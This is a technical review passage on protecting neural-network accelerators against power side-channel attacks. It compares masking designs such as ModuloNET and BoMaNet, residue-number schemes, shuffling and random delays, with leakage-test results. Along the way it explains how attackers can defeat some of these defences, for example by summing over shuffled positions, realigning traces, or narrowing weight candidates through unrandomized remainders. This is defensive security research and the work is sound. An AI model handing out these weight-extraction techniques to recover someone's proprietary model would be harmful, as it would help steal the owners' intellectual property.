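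A threshold implementation typically needs td + 1 shares for protection of order d, where t is the largest number of variables multiplied together. For AND, t is 2, so first-order protection takes three shares. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) instead uses domain-oriented masking, which also resists glitches but needs only two shares. This method adds a random bit to the products that mix shares and stores the results in registers before combining them with the other products.

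### Changing the network to suit the mask

*ModuloNET* uses arithmetic shares for weighted sums and Boolean shares for activation functions. To remove the sign problem, it changes the network to compute all sums modulo K. With K = 16, a pre-activation of 3 stays 3 and −2 becomes 14. The activation function treats numbers below 8 as positive and the rest as negative. This works only if K is large enough, because with K = 16 a sum of 9 would count as negative.

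On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 35.86% of images with K = 2¹³, 1.5% with 2¹⁴ and 1.23% with 2¹⁵. The hardware uses 2¹⁵, so each share has 15 bits. At this setting, accuracy was only 0.27 percentage points below that of a normal binary network. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a convolutional version lost 0.77 percentage points of accuracy.

A 15-bit adder with Boolean masking would need about 716 lookup tables and 45 random bits per cycle. With arithmetic shares, masking requires only a second ordinary adder, with 5 to 10 lookup tables, and 15 random bits. The saving for the whole chip is smaller because it also needs conversion circuits and a masked activation function. The fully connected versions of both designs use almost the same network, so their costs are comparable:

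| Design | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Cycles per inference | Random bits per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 1,833 | 1,125 | 2,913,294 | 0 |
| BoMaNet | 9,833 | 7,624 | 2,938,286 | 73 |
| ModuloNET | 5,635 | 5,009 | 2,914,134 | 96 |

*ModuloNET* uses 43% fewer lookup tables and 34% fewer flip-flops than *BoMaNet*, but more random bits. Neither paper reports energy consumption, which matters as much as area in a battery-powered product.

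### How far the leakage tests reach

Both designs ran on a research FPGA board. The researchers compared traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs, using Welch's t-test with the usual limit of 4.5. *BoMaNet* stayed within the limit for two million traces, except while processing the input pixels. Dubey and colleagues attribute this exception to the pixels themselves, which the attacker already knows. The *ModuloNET* results support this explanation, because its first layer showed no leakage when the chip split the pixels into shares beforehand.

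These tests are slow. Recording two million traces of *BoMaNet* took a week, and calculating one set of t-scores took another three days. *ModuloNET* reduced the hidden layers to 64 neurons and found no first-order leakage in two million traces. It also tested a short, randomly chosen part of the inference with ten million traces and again found none.

The complete *BoMaNet* design showed no second-order leakage in a test with one million traces. But when the researchers put 32 copies of a single masked AND gate on the chip, second-order leakage was clear after 500,000 traces. This leakage is expected with two shares, and it shows that the complete design passed the test because of noise rather than second-order security.

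The tests also can't detect a signal that depends only on the weights, because both sets of traces come from a network with the same weights. *ModuloNET* masks the inputs but reads each weight unmasked to decide whether to negate a share. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a profiled attack might exploit this but exclude such attacks, which is a serious omission for a mass-market product.

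Other research cited in the *ModuloNET* paper found that first-order secure FPGA designs can start to leak at high temperature, voltage or clock speed, when neighbouring wires influence each other more strongly. Adding shares isn't a simple fix, because straightforward extensions of masking to higher orders have repeatedly had flaws.

### Masked software and larger networks

*Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) presents masked operations for networks on embedded devices. It proves that the operations are secure individually and when combined, and reports a slowdown by a factor of about 2 to 5. This can't be compared with the 3.5% slowdown of *BoMaNet*, because *BoMaNet* uses a larger circuit to stay fast.

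Masked software depends on how the processor uses its registers. If it stores the second Boolean share in the register that held the first, the number of bits that flip is

HW(x₀ ⊕ x₁) = HW(x)

which is the Hamming weight of the unmasked value. A proof that treats the shares as separate doesn't cover this overwrite, so programmers also have to check the compiled program on the actual processor.

*ModuloNET* gives some reason to think masking could be practical for larger networks. A masked version with one convolutional layer needed 1.9 times as many lookup tables and 4.1 times as many flip-flops as the unmasked one, with almost no loss of speed. Adding layers wouldn't require more masking circuits, because the chip reuses the same ones for each layer. An accelerator that processes many neurons at once would lose this advantage, since each processing element would need its own protection.

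Masking networks with 8-bit weights in this way would take more hardware. An arithmetic share has to cover the whole range of the sum, so an 8-bit input in a design with 32-bit partial sums would become two 32-bit shares. The chip would perform two 8-by-32-bit multiplications instead of one 8-by-8-bit multiplication, which takes about eight times as much multiplier circuitry. Binary networks avoid the extra multiplier circuitry because they only negate the shares. Floating-point networks are even less suitable, since rounding would stop the shares from adding up to the correct result.

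Another proposal, for quantized networks, needs fewer resources. It replaces each number with its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. With 3, 5 and 7, neuron A's first product, 6, becomes (0, 1, 6), and −4 becomes (2, 1, 3). Adding the matching remainders and taking remainders again gives (2, 2, 2), which represents 2. *Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* (Morshedzadeh, Hajimohammadali and Jahanian, 2025) applies this method to LeNet-5 on an FPGA and reports up to three times as much resistance to CPA before the chip converts the remainders back into ordinary numbers, and twice as much afterwards, with no loss of accuracy.

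This is a modest gain, and it may not last once attackers adapt to the design. The remainders are not randomized, so an attacker who knows the divisors can predict the remainders. The method may even simplify the search, because the remainder after division by 7 depends only on the weight's own remainder, so the attacker has 7 candidates to test instead of 256. The attacker could then combine the results for all the divisors to find the weight.

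### Shuffling the order

CPA also requires the observer to know when the chip performs the targeted operation. If the chip performs n similar operations in a new random order each time, the targeted operation occurs at a given moment in only one trace out of n. If the other operations are unrelated to it, the correct candidate's correlation falls from r to r/n, and the attack needs n² times as many traces.

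The observer can recover much of this loss by adding up the signal from all n moments. The sum always includes the targeted operation, along with the n − 1 others, so the correlation is r/√n and the attack needs only n times as many traces. For a neuron with 784 multiplications in a digit network, that means 784 times as many traces instead of about 615,000 times as many. These figures are calculated under ideal conditions. When *BoMaNet* appeared, the papers that had suggested shuffling for neural networks had not implemented it.

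Shuffling the order of the neurons protects the weights differently from shuffling the multiplications within a neuron, because each neuron keeps the same sequence of partial sums. An observer who finds several first weights may not know which neurons they belong to, but the next partial sum depends on two weights of the same neuron and so links them. The observer doesn't need the neurons' original order, because a copy can arrange them differently as long as the next layer's weights match. Shuffling does help when neurons share an input, because adding up the measurements from the moments when they are processed recreates the mixed signal of parallel hardware, in which wrong candidates can have the highest correlation.

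If the chip shuffles the multiplications within each neuron, the observer no longer knows which products a partial sum contains. This stops the usual attack, which uses the weights already recovered for a neuron to find the next one. But shuffling doesn't change the neuron's pre-activation or activation state, because integer additions give the same total in any order. The attack by Coqueret and colleagues, which uses only activation states, could still work if the neurons are processed in a fixed order.

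Shuffling needs fewer random numbers than masking, and fewer still if the chip only picks a random starting point and then goes through the inputs in their normal order. This lowers the correlation at any one moment as much as a full shuffle does, but an observer who can identify the starting point in a trace knows the position of every other operation. A full shuffle doesn't have this weakness, but it makes the chip fetch weights from scattered addresses, which is slow if the weights are in external memory.

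### Random delays and the structure of the network

A chip can also insert idle cycles of random length. If these spread an operation evenly over 100 moments, the correlation at each one falls to about a hundredth, as with shuffling. The observer can undo this by realigning the traces if the operations have a recognisable shape. In the experiment with a voltage sensor on the same FPGA, each completed sum caused a sharp drop in the sensor's reading, and Dubey and colleagues suggest using such patterns for alignment. Horvath and colleagues had to correct similar shifts on GPUs, where they occur without any countermeasure.

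Attackers may not need to align the traces. *Don't Learn What You Already Know* (Masure, Cristiani and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks based on deep learning as a de facto standard in cryptography, because they can break implementations, even those that use hiding or masking, without preparing the traces. Random delays are therefore more useful for making a masked chip harder to attack than as a defence on their own.

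None of these methods hides the size of the network. *ModuloNET* spends 785 cycles on each neuron in its first layer, one for each of the 784 inputs and one for the bias, whatever the random numbers are. An observer who can see where each neuron and layer begins can count the inputs and the neurons. Hiding the structure requires a separate defence, such as Morshedzadeh and colleagues' DNN-Alias, which changes how the layers run so that their traces look alike, while keeping the added running time within a limit set by the user.

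A masked network gives the same answers as an unmasked one, so an attacker can still try to copy it from its inputs and outputs. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues use the number of queries this black-box attack needs as a standard for how much protection is enough. They tested *ModuloNET* with about 2²⁰ traces, while the best black-box attack they knew of needed at least 2^21.5 queries for a small network. Once a power attack needs more queries than a black-box attack, the attacker can switch to the black-box attack, so further masking adds little protection.
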